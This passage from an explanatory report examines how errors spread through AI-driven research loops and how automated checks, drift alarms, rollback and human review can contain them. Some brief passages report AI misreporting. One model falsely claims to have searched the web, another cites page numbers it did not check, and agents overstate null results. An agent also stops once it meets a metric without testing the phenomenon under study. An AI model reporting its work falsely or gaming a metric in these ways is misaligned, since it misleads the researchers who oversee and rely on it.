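Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, had already replied in December 2023 to earlier criticism online. According to Chemistry World (2024), he supplied more data and maintained that the laboratory had made the reported compounds. He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

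In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data and reanalysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and classed four as inconclusive, and reviewers assessed this work. The success rate is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63% instead of 71%. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily to science. The revised article is titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

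### Interpretation and novelty

Much of the gap between 35 problems and four inconclusive results comes from different definitions of success. Under the correction, either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence for the specific ordered compound the calculations predicted. By the correction's standard, 10% of the reported successes lacked clear support from X-rays.

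That 10% covers only whether a target was present in the samples counted as successes, so it is not the error rate of everything the software passed to the planner. The manual analysis did not confirm that the targets were pure, while the planner relied on estimated weights and a 50% threshold. A poor fit can identify the right compound and still give the wrong weight. The correction also does not report how often the software missed a target that was there. The manual results did not feed back into A-Lab's decisions. The influence of its misreadings on later experiments therefore remains unmeasured.

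The novelty problem arose before any experiment, when the team looked for compounds missing from a database of experimental structures and two other collections. Those sources did not cover every known disordered version. Establishing that a compound is new requires a literature search with a clear rule for when two structures count as the same material, because even a perfect reading of the X-ray pattern cannot show whether someone has made the compound before.

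The mistake has recurred elsewhere. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) reports that Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, predicted compounds that were already in its training data. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, repeats the original A-Lab figure of 41 "novel compounds", so an extractor could still pick up the withdrawn figure.

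Some of A-Lab's failures corrected errors made earlier in the loop. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a common compound that DFT calculations had wrongly shown to be highly unstable. Szymanski and colleagues traced three of the 17 failed targets to probable errors in the calculations. Another 11 failed because reactions were too slow, and two of the missing targets formed after people reground the powders and heated them further. If the loop had treated every failure as evidence against the predicted crystal, most of its conclusions would have been wrong.

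### The society of 936 research agents

Agents that study software can test many claims by running code, without lab equipment. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, describes the largest trial so far. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the preprint to 19 November 2026, and Maier (2026) gives a detailed account of it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

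For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. The project began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them.

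In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. This is encouraging, but the detection rate is unknown because Maier does not report how many wrong claims went uncorrected. The figures also cover only one laboratory.

Reading the drafts was a weak check. Referees in the agents' own journal who saw only the text objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If faulty and corrected drafts were equally common, an objection would raise the chance that a draft was faulty only from 50% to 52%.

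The referees' reading produced many useful suspicions, but it took running code to find out which were right. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The two trials used different material, so their accuracy can't be compared directly.

Whether a code run catches an error also depends on what it tests. Agents that recomputed headline findings from saved output files reproduced every claim they checked. This confirmed the arithmetic but would not have exposed a faulty experiment. One agent withdrew a paper after finding that benchmark answers had leaked into its system. Its accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it, and rerunning the original program would presumably have returned 91.7% again. The agent found the leak because the journal's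 editor had read the code of three other submissions, found a mismatch between code and claim in each, and issued a warning.

Agents were least reliable when they had to explain what a result meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The program ran and produced real numbers, but the conclusion was false.

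Maier reports no test of whether false results passed from one study into later ones, though the public archive and the ledger could support one. The agents' citation chains were no deeper than chance would predict, but citations alone cannot show whether false results spread, since an agent may cite a false result to refute it or reuse its code without citing it. Maier reports that many agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots, so a false result that one agent missed, others could miss too. In separate controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

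### The cost and delay of a test

How often a loop can get an outside check depends heavily on its field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing and is often immediate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

| Field | Outside test | Cost or delay | What can still go wrong |
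|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Negligible, often immediate | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
| Machine learning | Running the code | Often minutes to hours | The experiment measures the wrong thing |
| Crystal prediction | DFT | Computer time | The predictor and the calculation share an assumption |
| Inorganic synthesis | Making and scanning a powder | About 21 recipes a day in A-Lab | Software misreads the scan |
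| Biomedicine | Laboratory and clinical tests | Often months or longer | The result only partly answers the question |

Torres describes a real case of the risk in the first row, in which the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication differed from the version that the proof checker verified.

The longer a test takes, the more a loop can build on an error before the test exposes it. If a loop stores 20 untested predictions a day, a one-day test exposes a mistake after about 20 new records, and a six-month test after about 3,600. Six months is a realistic wait even in materials science. Ceder told Popular Science, in *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, that making a new compound by hand sometimes takes two weeks, and that people sometimes work for six months without success.

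Faster prediction makes the shortage of tests worse. GNoME added 381,000 crystals to the list of stable candidates. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt them all. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) describes a loop intended to shorten the wait by combining knowledge extracted by a language model with rapid optical measurements of each sample. In biology, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents turned existing mouse-brain data into research leads in 32 minutes. Those leads still need laboratory experiments.

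A single experiment may not settle such a lead. Suppose 10% of a loop's biological hypotheses are true, and a test comes out positive for 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. After one positive result, the chance that a hypothesis is true is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 31%.

A second, independent positive result raises the chance from 31% to 64%. If the second test has the same fault as the first, such as a contaminated cell line, the chance may stay close to 31%, even after another few months of work and two results that agree.

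## Automatic checks that catch errors and drift

Experiments are too slow and expensive to test every record, so a loop has to screen most of its data with less demanding checks. Manoj and colleagues ordered the checks for their electro-optic database by the resources they require. The least demanding need only a record and its source text, and the most demanding automatic ones need a trained model.

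### Format and source text

A program first tests the label and unit, as the verification gate does, and then compares the value with the passage it came from. If the passage reads "15.5 pm/V" and the record has 155 pm/V, the program holds back the record. Of the defences against invented values, this one takes the least work, because an invented number usually doesn't appear in the passage.

A check that is too literal rejects good data. Some authors write Pockels coefficients with the symbol γ instead of r. When Manoj and colleagues added this and similar conventions to their program, it recovered all five coefficients for one crystal. A literal check would have discarded them.

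A number can match the paper verbatim and still be misinterpreted. The "110" that entered the database as a coefficient of cadmium telluride appears in the paper as the name of a crystal direction. The misread 373 in the polymer example would also pass the check, because the paper prints 373.

### Physical laws

Some physical laws set absolute limits, so checking a value against them can catch an error even when no other paper reports the property. For example, a battery material can't store more charge than its chemistry allows, and a crystal's symmetry forces some of its coefficients to be zero.

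Other laws connect several values in the same paper. For one kind of shear, two piezoelectric coefficients, d and e, and the stiffness c must satisfy

e = 2dc.

The pipeline had extracted e = 5.16 C/m² and c = 25 GPa from the potassium niobate paper. These values imply that d is 103 pm/V, but the database had 10.73 pm/V. The nearly tenfold gap revealed the unit mistake and suggested how to fix it.

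Measured values never satisfy such a law exactly, so the program calculates

z = (reported value − implied value) / σ,

where σ is the combined uncertainty, and flags the set of values if z is above 3 or below −3. Manoj and colleagues tested 16 laws of this kind on complete published data for barium titanate and potassium niobate. They then inserted ten realistic errors, one at a time, and eight of them broke at least one law. A dropped decimal point gave a z of 17.9, and a clamped value stored as unclamped gave 8.9. The broken laws also helped to locate the error. A wrong value for one potassium niobate coefficient broke exactly the four laws that contain it.

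Checks against the laws did not catch a number copied from the neighbouring table cell or a 10% error in a barium titanate coefficient. The paper reports that coefficient as 105 pm/V, and the other constants imply 105.2 with an uncertainty of 11.6, so raising the reported value to 115.5 gives a z of only 0.9.

The test was small, with only ten errors, and its data were favourable because the original researchers had fitted these constants to be consistent with one another. Extracted data are messier. In the audit of 112 accepted values, simple checks that needed no reference data caught 21 of the 30 proven defects and also flagged five correct values. Two of the nine missed defects were unit errors that the program couldn't test against the law because the stiffness values it needed were incomplete or mislabelled.

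A check based on a physical law can also miss an error that affects both of the values it compares. A polymer's glass transition temperature is below its melting point, so a stored glass transition of 373 °C is impossible if the paper gives a melting point of 240 °C. But if the extractor has misread kelvin as Celsius for both values, the database holds 373 °C and 513 °C, which are in the right order and pass the check.

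### Agreement between papers

When several papers report the same quantity, a program can look for the value that doesn't fit. The mean and standard deviation are poor tools for this because the wrong value distorts both. Manoj and colleagues use the median instead. For each value they take the base-10 logarithm y and compute

z = 0.6745 × (y − median) / max(MAD, 0.03),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the logarithms from their own median. The constant 0.6745 makes the score comparable to an ordinary number of standard deviations. The program flags scores above 3.5 or below −3.5.

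Suppose five papers report a coefficient whose true value is about 100 pm/V, and one record is ten times too high.

| Value (pm/V) | Logarithm | Distance from median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1.964 | −0.057 | −0.98 |
| 100 | 2.000 | −0.021 | −0.36 |
| 105 | 2.021 | 0 | 0 |
| 115 | 2.061 | 0.040 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.000 | 0.979 | 16.7 |

The median absolute distance is 0.040, so the wrong value scores 16.7. With the mean and standard deviation, it would score only 1.78. No value in a set of five can score above 1.79 that way, however wrong it is, because a value further from the rest also increases the standard deviation.

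The wrong value lies 0.979 from the median, almost exactly one power of ten, so the program divides it by ten and stores the result beside the original as a suggested repair. In the team's synthetic benchmark, 92% of such repairs came close to the truth. The others were for different errors that happened to lie near a power of ten. Confusing kelvins with degrees Celsius shifts a value by 273 rather than multiplying it, so a polymer loop would need a separate test for that error.

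The minimum of 0.03 in the formula allows for ordinary differences between laboratories. Without it, four copies of one measurement would give a MAD of zero, and any independent result would appear infinitely far off. Even with the minimum, the method flags a fifth value more than about 43% above the copies, although that value may be the only independent measurement in the group. The method also needs at least three reports, and it favours the wrong value if most of them share a mistake.

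### A prediction made without the record

For a property that only one paper reports, a program can train a predictor on the other records and measure the distance between the stored value and the prediction. It divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance across the whole database, which again gives a scale like standard deviations. It then flags scores above 3.5.

If the predictor typically misses by 15 °C, the scale is 22 °C. Polymer A has a stored value of 373 °C, but the prediction based on its relatives is 110 °C, so it scores about 12. If the extractor has misread the whole family, however, the prediction for A is near 370 °C and A passes, while a correct record of 100 °C in the same family scores about 12 and is flagged.

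When the program checks a record, it should leave every record of the same material out of the training data, because one of them may be a copy of the record being checked. The check also can't distinguish an error from an exceptional material. It flagged 20 of the 232 accepted electro-optic records, and about half of those 20 had legitimate values.

### What the checks catch together

Manoj and colleagues tested all these checks, except the format and source check, on their artificial database of about 1,300 records, 15% of which were wrong.

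| Check | Share of all errors caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Physical range | 38% of unit errors | 100% |
| Physical law | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between papers | 58% | 98% |
| Prediction without the record | 72% | 84% |
| All combined | 81% | 85% |

The combined checks caught every unit error, at least 96% of swapped labels and lost conditions, and 78% of copied errors. They did worst on errors that look plausible, catching 68% of invented values, 57% of misread digits and 55% of values filed under the wrong material. The prediction check mattered most for rarely studied materials. Comparing papers is useless for materials with only one or two reports, but the combined checks still caught 75–79% of the errors in them.

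In a database of this size, the percentages imply about 186 flagged records, 158 wrong and 28 good. Removing them all would leave 37 wrong records among 1,114, or about 3%, down from 15%. The benchmark probably overstates how well the prediction check works, because its true values came from a smooth formula and real materials are harder to predict. It also contains few systematic errors apart from copied values, so the 81% is a poor estimate of performance in a loop whose extractor misreads a whole family.

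Filtering also discards good data. When only 5% of the records were wrong, 45% of the flagged records were correct. With no errors at all, the prediction check still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them made the predictor slightly worse. A loop that improves its extractor but keeps its old filter will therefore throw away proportionally more good data, including some of the unusual materials it is looking for. Giving suspicious records less weight is safer than deleting them. Manoj and colleagues also keep every rejected record with the reason it was rejected, so a later review can reverse the decision.

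### Language models as checkers

Another way to check a record is to have a language model read the paper again. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model extracted data five times from each of 18 papers about how calcium binds to a heart protein. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were correct in all five runs. Another 19.2% were correct in only some runs, so repetition can expose those errors, but it can't expose the 4.4% that were wrong every time.

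In a second test, the models judged whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria. Romanov and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of two scientists, using only the cases where the scientists agreed.

| Split among five runs of one model | Majority answer matched the scientists |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

A split vote is thus a useful warning, since 55% is barely better than chance on a yes-or-no question. But 82% to 93% of votes were unanimous, depending on the model. At the middle of that range, roughly half of wrong answers would come from unanimous votes, which give no warning.

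Five different models combined matched the scientists in 93.3% of cases, compared with 89.2% for five runs of one model. The 89.2% appears to be an average over the models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 91.8%. A laboratory that already uses the best model may therefore gain much less from combining models.

The comparison also exposed mistakes in the scientists' reference data for the calcium papers, including a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature. Nearly all the models had disagreed with the reference data at the same points. The same pattern would appear if all the models misread a paper in the same way, so a person still has to check the paper to find out whether the models or the reference data are right.

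Planting errors in data shows how many a checker would find, which agreement between models does not. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, put deliberate mistakes into data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the data against the documents. Claude found 2 of the 39 mistakes, one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random sentences. It missed all seven wrong policy types and all the entries the team had swapped between columns or between documents. For the swapped entries, it cited page numbers as the source of the misplaced text.

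That result is weak evidence about current models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and the team used simple prompts and gave it five documents at a time. The page numbers are a more lasting concern, because a citation looks like evidence that the checker compared the entry with the page. A program can test the citation by searching the cited page for the text.

### Why agreement can mislead

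If two models make independent mistakes, their agreement is strong evidence. Suppose one accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. Both will accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

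where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, the rate of shared errors rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. At worst it reaches 5%, and the better model's mistakes all go unnoticed.

Shared training data is a likely cause of this correlation. If two models learned from the same textbooks and websites that softening temperatures are normally given in degrees Celsius, both will tend to read an unlabelled column that way. The second model can still catch a random slip by the first, but its agreement adds almost no evidence about the unit.

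Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared training data might explain this agreement, but that is an inference, because Kim and colleagues did not compare training data directly. A badly scanned page can also mislead two models that have nothing in common.

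Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k models whose mistakes have an average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

When nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.391. Their nine votes were therefore worth only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of such models would provide only 1/0.391 = 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators disagreed strongly on about a third of the questions, so some of the models' "mistakes" may have been reasonable readings. But the models also provided only about two independent votes when they judged which of two answers was better.

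Repeated runs of one model share even more errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from several models on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

Choosing a checker from another developer does not reliably reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' internal activity and judge whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy mattered at least as much as using different model families.

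Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing any correct answers. A program gives each model two claims that can't both be true, such as "this column is in degrees Celsius" and "this column is in kelvins". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted at least one false claim. But if the column is actually in kelvins and both models confidently accept Celsius and reject kelvins, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

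### Watching the loop from cycle to cycle

Running the extractor on the same gold set in every cycle can show whether the loop as a whole is getting worse, which checks on single records don't show. Manoj and colleagues rejected two changes to their pipeline this way: the pass over page images that lowered precision, and a new prompt that was meant to improve source tracking but caused recall to collapse.

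Smaller changes are harder to judge. If a new prompt makes 14 answers worse and six better in a gold set of 303, the score falls by 2.6 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The score can also change even when nobody has edited the loop, because companies update the models they host. Romanov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro was good at searching the web for advice on writing prompts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly skipped the search, and its output usually included a false claim that it had searched. The prompt it then wrote for itself scored 32.5 points lower than the prompt written by experts.

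A fixed gold set can't reveal problems with papers unlike those in it, so a loop that moves from polymers to ceramics also needs checks on a fresh sample of its newest records. Suppose people check 100 new records in every cycle and normally find five errors. A simple alarm set about three standard deviations above normal would go off at 12 errors. If the true error rate rose from 5% to 8%, that alarm would have only a 10% chance of going off in any one cycle.

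Factories have long used a cumulative sum to catch small, lasting changes sooner. After each cycle, the program subtracts 6.5, which is halfway between five and eight, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero if it would fall below zero. If the alarm level is 7, a run of 8, 7, 9, 8 and 9 errors gives totals of 1.5, 2, 4.5, 6 and 8.5. The alarm goes off in the fifth cycle, although no count came near 12.

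The loop's operators can test the checks by planting records they know are wrong. Suppose they plant 50 and the checks stop 40, or 80%. If the checks also stopped 120 real errors, about 30 more probably got through (120 × 0.2/0.8). This estimate works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the operators planted only tenfold unit errors, the checks would appear to catch everything, but in the benchmark they missed almost half of the values filed under the wrong material. The operators also have to remove every planted record before training.

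A frozen copy of an earlier version helps operators find the cause of a change. If the average softening temperature in new records jumps by 15 °C, they can run both versions on the same new papers. If the frozen copy also shows the jump, the new papers probably differ from earlier ones. If only the current version shows it, something in the tools has changed, and the operators can read the papers on which the two versions disagree. The frozen copy keeps any faults it already had, so this comparison reveals only later drift.

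### Stopping, rolling back and tracing the damage

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a response that the loop can't override. A reasonable rule is to keep the last good version in use and block new records and tool changes until someone finds the cause. The cumulative sum also suggests how far to roll back. In the example above, the total was last zero just before the first of the five cycles, so the version from that point is a better choice than the one from the fourth cycle.

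A rollback has to restore the data, prompts, code and model weights together, because restoring an old predictor won't help if it trains again on the bad records. Manoj and colleagues recommend numbered releases of the database with a log of every change, so that a team can retrain a model on corrected data and see what the correction changed. A laboratory can't restore a version of a hosted language model that the provider has withdrawn, and it may not know which version it used. Ding could not recover the exact model versions used for the main results and had to repeat part of the study with a recorded version.

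Rolling everything back also discards good work, so it is better to trace the error if the records allow it. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends an existing web standard for provenance to AI agents. It links prompts, responses and decisions to the data and tasks they affected, so that a researcher can find where an error began and which steps passed it on. Its developers have so far evaluated it only in a preliminary trial. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, recommends recording several things for every decision a model makes:

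- the model and its version
- the exact input and settings
- the model's stated uncertainty
- the rule that turned its output into an action
- the action and what followed from it

With such records, a team can trace the kelvin mistake from polymer A's wrong value back to the version of the extractor that produced it. Every other record from that version is suspect, especially those from tables with no unit. The team can then identify each dataset that contained a wrong record, each predictor trained on those datasets, and each pseudo-label those predictors supplied. Without this second step, the team might delete A's 373 °C but leave the 318 °C that the predictor had derived from it for polymer B.

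The forward search should not treat a measurement as wrong just because an error led the loop to make it. If the laboratory measured C at 110 °C, that value is sound even though the loop chose C because of a mistake. After a few cycles, the search may reach nearly every model in the loop. Provenance shows which models an error could have affected, but the team has to retrain without the bad records to learn how much the error changed them.

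### Estimating the error rate from a few human checks

A loop may have a language model that can judge 10,000 records cheaply and people who can check only 200. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The method uses the human checks to measure how far the machine's average is off, then corrects for it:

estimate = (average machine label on all N records) + (average of human label minus machine label on the n checked records).

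Suppose the machine labels 8% of 10,000 new records as wrong, and people check a separate random sample of 200 records that the machine has also labeled.

| | People find it wrong | People find it correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels it wrong | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Machine labels it correct | 11 | 174 | 185 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

In the sample, people found an error rate of 12% and the machine 7.5%, so the machine's figure is 4.5 points too low. The corrected estimate is 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. Its 95% confidence interval is

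± 1.96 × √(σ²(difference)/n + σ²(machine)/N),

where the first variance is that of the difference between human and machine labels. Here the interval is ±3.5 points, compared with ±4.5 from the human checks alone. The machine labels alone would give 8 ± 0.5%, which is far more precise and wrong.

The correction removes the systematic error in the machine's judgement from the estimated rate, but it does not identify which of the 10,000 records are wrong.

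*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions. The checked records must come from the same population as the rest, as in a random sample. The machine must not have trained on the checked records, or it will look more accurate than it is and the interval will be too narrow. The information the machine uses must be available for every record. The human labels must also be right, because if the reviewers misread the unit too, the correction keeps their mistake.

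A changing loop easily breaks the first assumption. Human checks of polymer records from cycle 1 can't correct the machine's judgement of ceramic records in cycle 10. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that earlier versions of the method had no general way to handle such a shift, and proposes several. The simplest precaution is to draw a new sample for human checking in each cycle.

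The sample can include some kinds of records more often than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) shows how to get valid confidence intervals while choosing strategically which cases to label. For example, a loop can check half of its doubtful records and 5% of the others, chosen at random within each group, if it counts each checked doubtful record twice and each of the other checked records 20 times. If reviewers skip papers that are hard to read, the estimate is biased, even if it uses only the human checks.

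A poor machine judge can make the basic estimate less precise than one from human checks alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to zero leaves only the human labels, so with a suitable λ the estimate is at least as precise as one from human checks alone.

The method reduces the human labeling needed but can't eliminate it. Poulet and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for the number of human labels a study needs and warn that counting machine labels as human ones leads to samples that are too small. In the example above, an interval of ±2 points would take about 650 human checks with machine labels and about 1,000 without them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no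 more capable than the model it is judging, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

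## Where people review the loop, what they catch and what the rules require

Machine labels can make a small number of human checks more useful but can't replace them, so the operators of a loop have to decide which steps people should review. A person can step in when the loop accepts data, adopts a retrained model or a new tool, proposes an experiment, or releases a result.

### What a person can still see

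The kelvin mistake in the polymer loop looks different at each point.

| Review point | Still visible | Hard to see | What waiting holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting data | The paper prints 373 K and the record has 373 °C | Whether other records share the mistake | New records reach the predictor later |
| Adopting a model or tool | Estimates for one family jump by 200 °C, or a new function never reads the unit | Which record caused the jump | The old version stays in use |
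| Approving an experiment | A predicted softening point of 318 °C for an ordinary-looking polymer | Good polymers that the loop ranked too low | Equipment stands idle |
| Releasing a result | A claim that contradicts known chemistry | Wrong data behind an unsurprising claim | Publication |

The reviewer has a single record and its source side by side only at admission. The difficulty is the number of records to check. Manoj and colleagues estimate that a check takes seconds if the record stores its paper, page, table cell and original passage. At 30 seconds each, 1,500 checks take about 12 hours. If the reviewer first has to spend ten minutes finding the paper and passage, the same checks take 250 hours.

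Reviewers make far fewer decisions about new models and tools than about individual records, and each decision affects more data. One function may write thousands of records, so reading it can prevent more errors than correcting its output. In the Never-Ending Language Learner, rejecting one bad phrase blocked every entry the phrase would have added. A reviewer learns more from the code and a sample of the changed outputs than from a higher validation score alone, which the loop has already used.

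Before an experiment, a person can check why the loop predicts such a high value by tracing the estimate to the records behind it. Doing this after publication takes much longer. A-Lab's formal correction appeared more than two years after the original article.

### What a delay costs

Reviewers who look only every few cycles let errors build up in between. The simple model of growing bias gives a rough idea of how much. In that model, each cycle multiplies the existing bias by λ = g(1 − α) and adds new bias c. Suppose that every k cycles, reviewers remove a share r of the bias by correcting the records behind it and retraining the predictor. The bias then stays within a limit if

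(1 − r)λᵏ < 1.

The runaway loop in the earlier example had λ = 1.04 and c = 1 °C. If reviewers remove 80% of its bias every ten cycles, the bias eventually settles into climbing to 17 °C before each review and dropping to 3.4 °C after it. If they do this every five cycles, it climbs only to about 7 °C. If they remove just 20% of the bias each time, they have to review at least every five cycles to keep it from growing without limit. These figures are illustrative, but imperfect reviewers can evidently keep a runaway loop's bias bounded if they review it often enough.

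Waiting for a reviewer also delays work, and how much depends on where in the loop the review happens. A loop can hold back new records or a new tool and keep working with the previous version, but a laboratory with no approved experiments has to stop. A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day, so it would lose around 40 experiments over a weekend without a reviewer. Approving a batch in advance avoids most of that loss, although the later experiments in the batch then can't use the earlier results.

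### Suspicious records first, or a random sample

Reviewers can rarely read every record, so they need a way to choose which ones to read. Manoj and colleagues divide each automatic check's score by the threshold at which the check raises a flag, then rank records by their largest ratio. In their artificial database, where 15% of records were wrong, the highest-ranked 10% contained 64% of all errors, and the highest-ranked 15% contained 83%. At those rates, 10,000 records would include 1,500 errors, of which the top 1,000 records would contain 960 and the top 1,500 would contain 1,245.

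| Records, most suspicious first | Errors among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 960 | 96% |
| Next 500 | 285 | 57% |
| Remaining 8,500 | 255 | 3% |

A random sample of 1,000 records would contain about 150 errors. The ranking is close to the best possible at the top of the list, because 1,000 records can hold at most 67% of 1,500 errors. After the first 1,500 records, a reviewer has to read about 33 more to find each additional error.

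Manoj and colleagues warn that these percentages don't predict what would happen in a real database, and systematic errors give good reason to doubt that they would hold there. If the extractor has misread a whole polymer family, the wrong records will be consistent with one another and can get low suspicion scores. A reviewer who always starts at the top of the list may never reach them. Checking the top of the list also can't give an error rate for the whole database, because the most suspicious records are ranked first.

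Random samples find few errors but can measure how common they are. If a share p of the records is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of records contain errors, a sample of 20 has a 0.95²⁰ = 36% chance of containing none. When a sample of n records contains no errors, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5% for p gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. For larger samples, this limit is close to 3/n.

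| Random records checked | Chance of missing a 1% error rate | Chance of missing a 5% error rate | Upper limit if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically zero | 1.0% |

One error among the 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the records are independent, but errors cluster by paper, so 300 records from ten papers give much less information about the database than 300 records from 300 papers. The average error rate can also be low even when a small group of records is very bad. If the misread family makes up 0.5% of the database, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of it.

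A laboratory with time for 1,000 checks could check the 700 most suspicious records and a random sample of 300. With the figures above, it would find over 200 fewer errors than if it checked the 1,000 most suspicious records, but the random sample would let it estimate its error rate to within about four percentage points.

Some records also matter more than others, whatever their suspicion score. A loop that ranks records by stored value would act on the largest values first, and in the same artificial database about 18 of the 20 largest were errors. Checking every record behind the next few experiments takes little time and protects the most expensive step.

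### What reviewers have caught

Few studies compare research agents with and without human review, and most of the direct evidence comes from individual cases. The most detailed case is in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reanalysed a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease. The agent wrote its own plan from the clinical aims alone in nine runs, and received a detailed plan written by the investigators in another nine.

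When it followed its own plan, the agent dropped 184 eyes from the first analysis in seven of the nine runs. Its cutoff for including a patient used "greater than" where the original study used "greater than or equal to", or the reverse. Because separate runs made the same mistake, repeating the analysis and comparing the answers would not have exposed it.

The human plan mostly fixed this problem, and seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes. But all eight included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan excluded it, with an explanation. In four of them, an estimate that should have been 1.43 came out between 1.22 and 1.26. One of those four also split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867, so a loop that kept the highest-scoring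 version would have kept this one.

The reviewers traced these errors by reading the code. They already knew the correct results, so they could look for the cause wherever a number differed. Wu and colleagues point out that real projects have no such reference, and that checking code line by line takes a lot of time.

A reviewer with the right experience can sometimes catch an error from the plan or a plot alone. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) describes an agent that simulates a crystal whose copper atoms can jump between two positions. The researchers wanted to study these jumps. They asked the agent to train a fast model of the forces between atoms and to stop once the average error on a held-out test fell below 0.10 electronvolts per ångström. The agent reached 0.082 in 44 minutes and stopped. Its simulations had lasted only one picosecond each, too short for any copper atom to jump.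 The test data came from equally short simulations, so the model passed without being tested on a jump.

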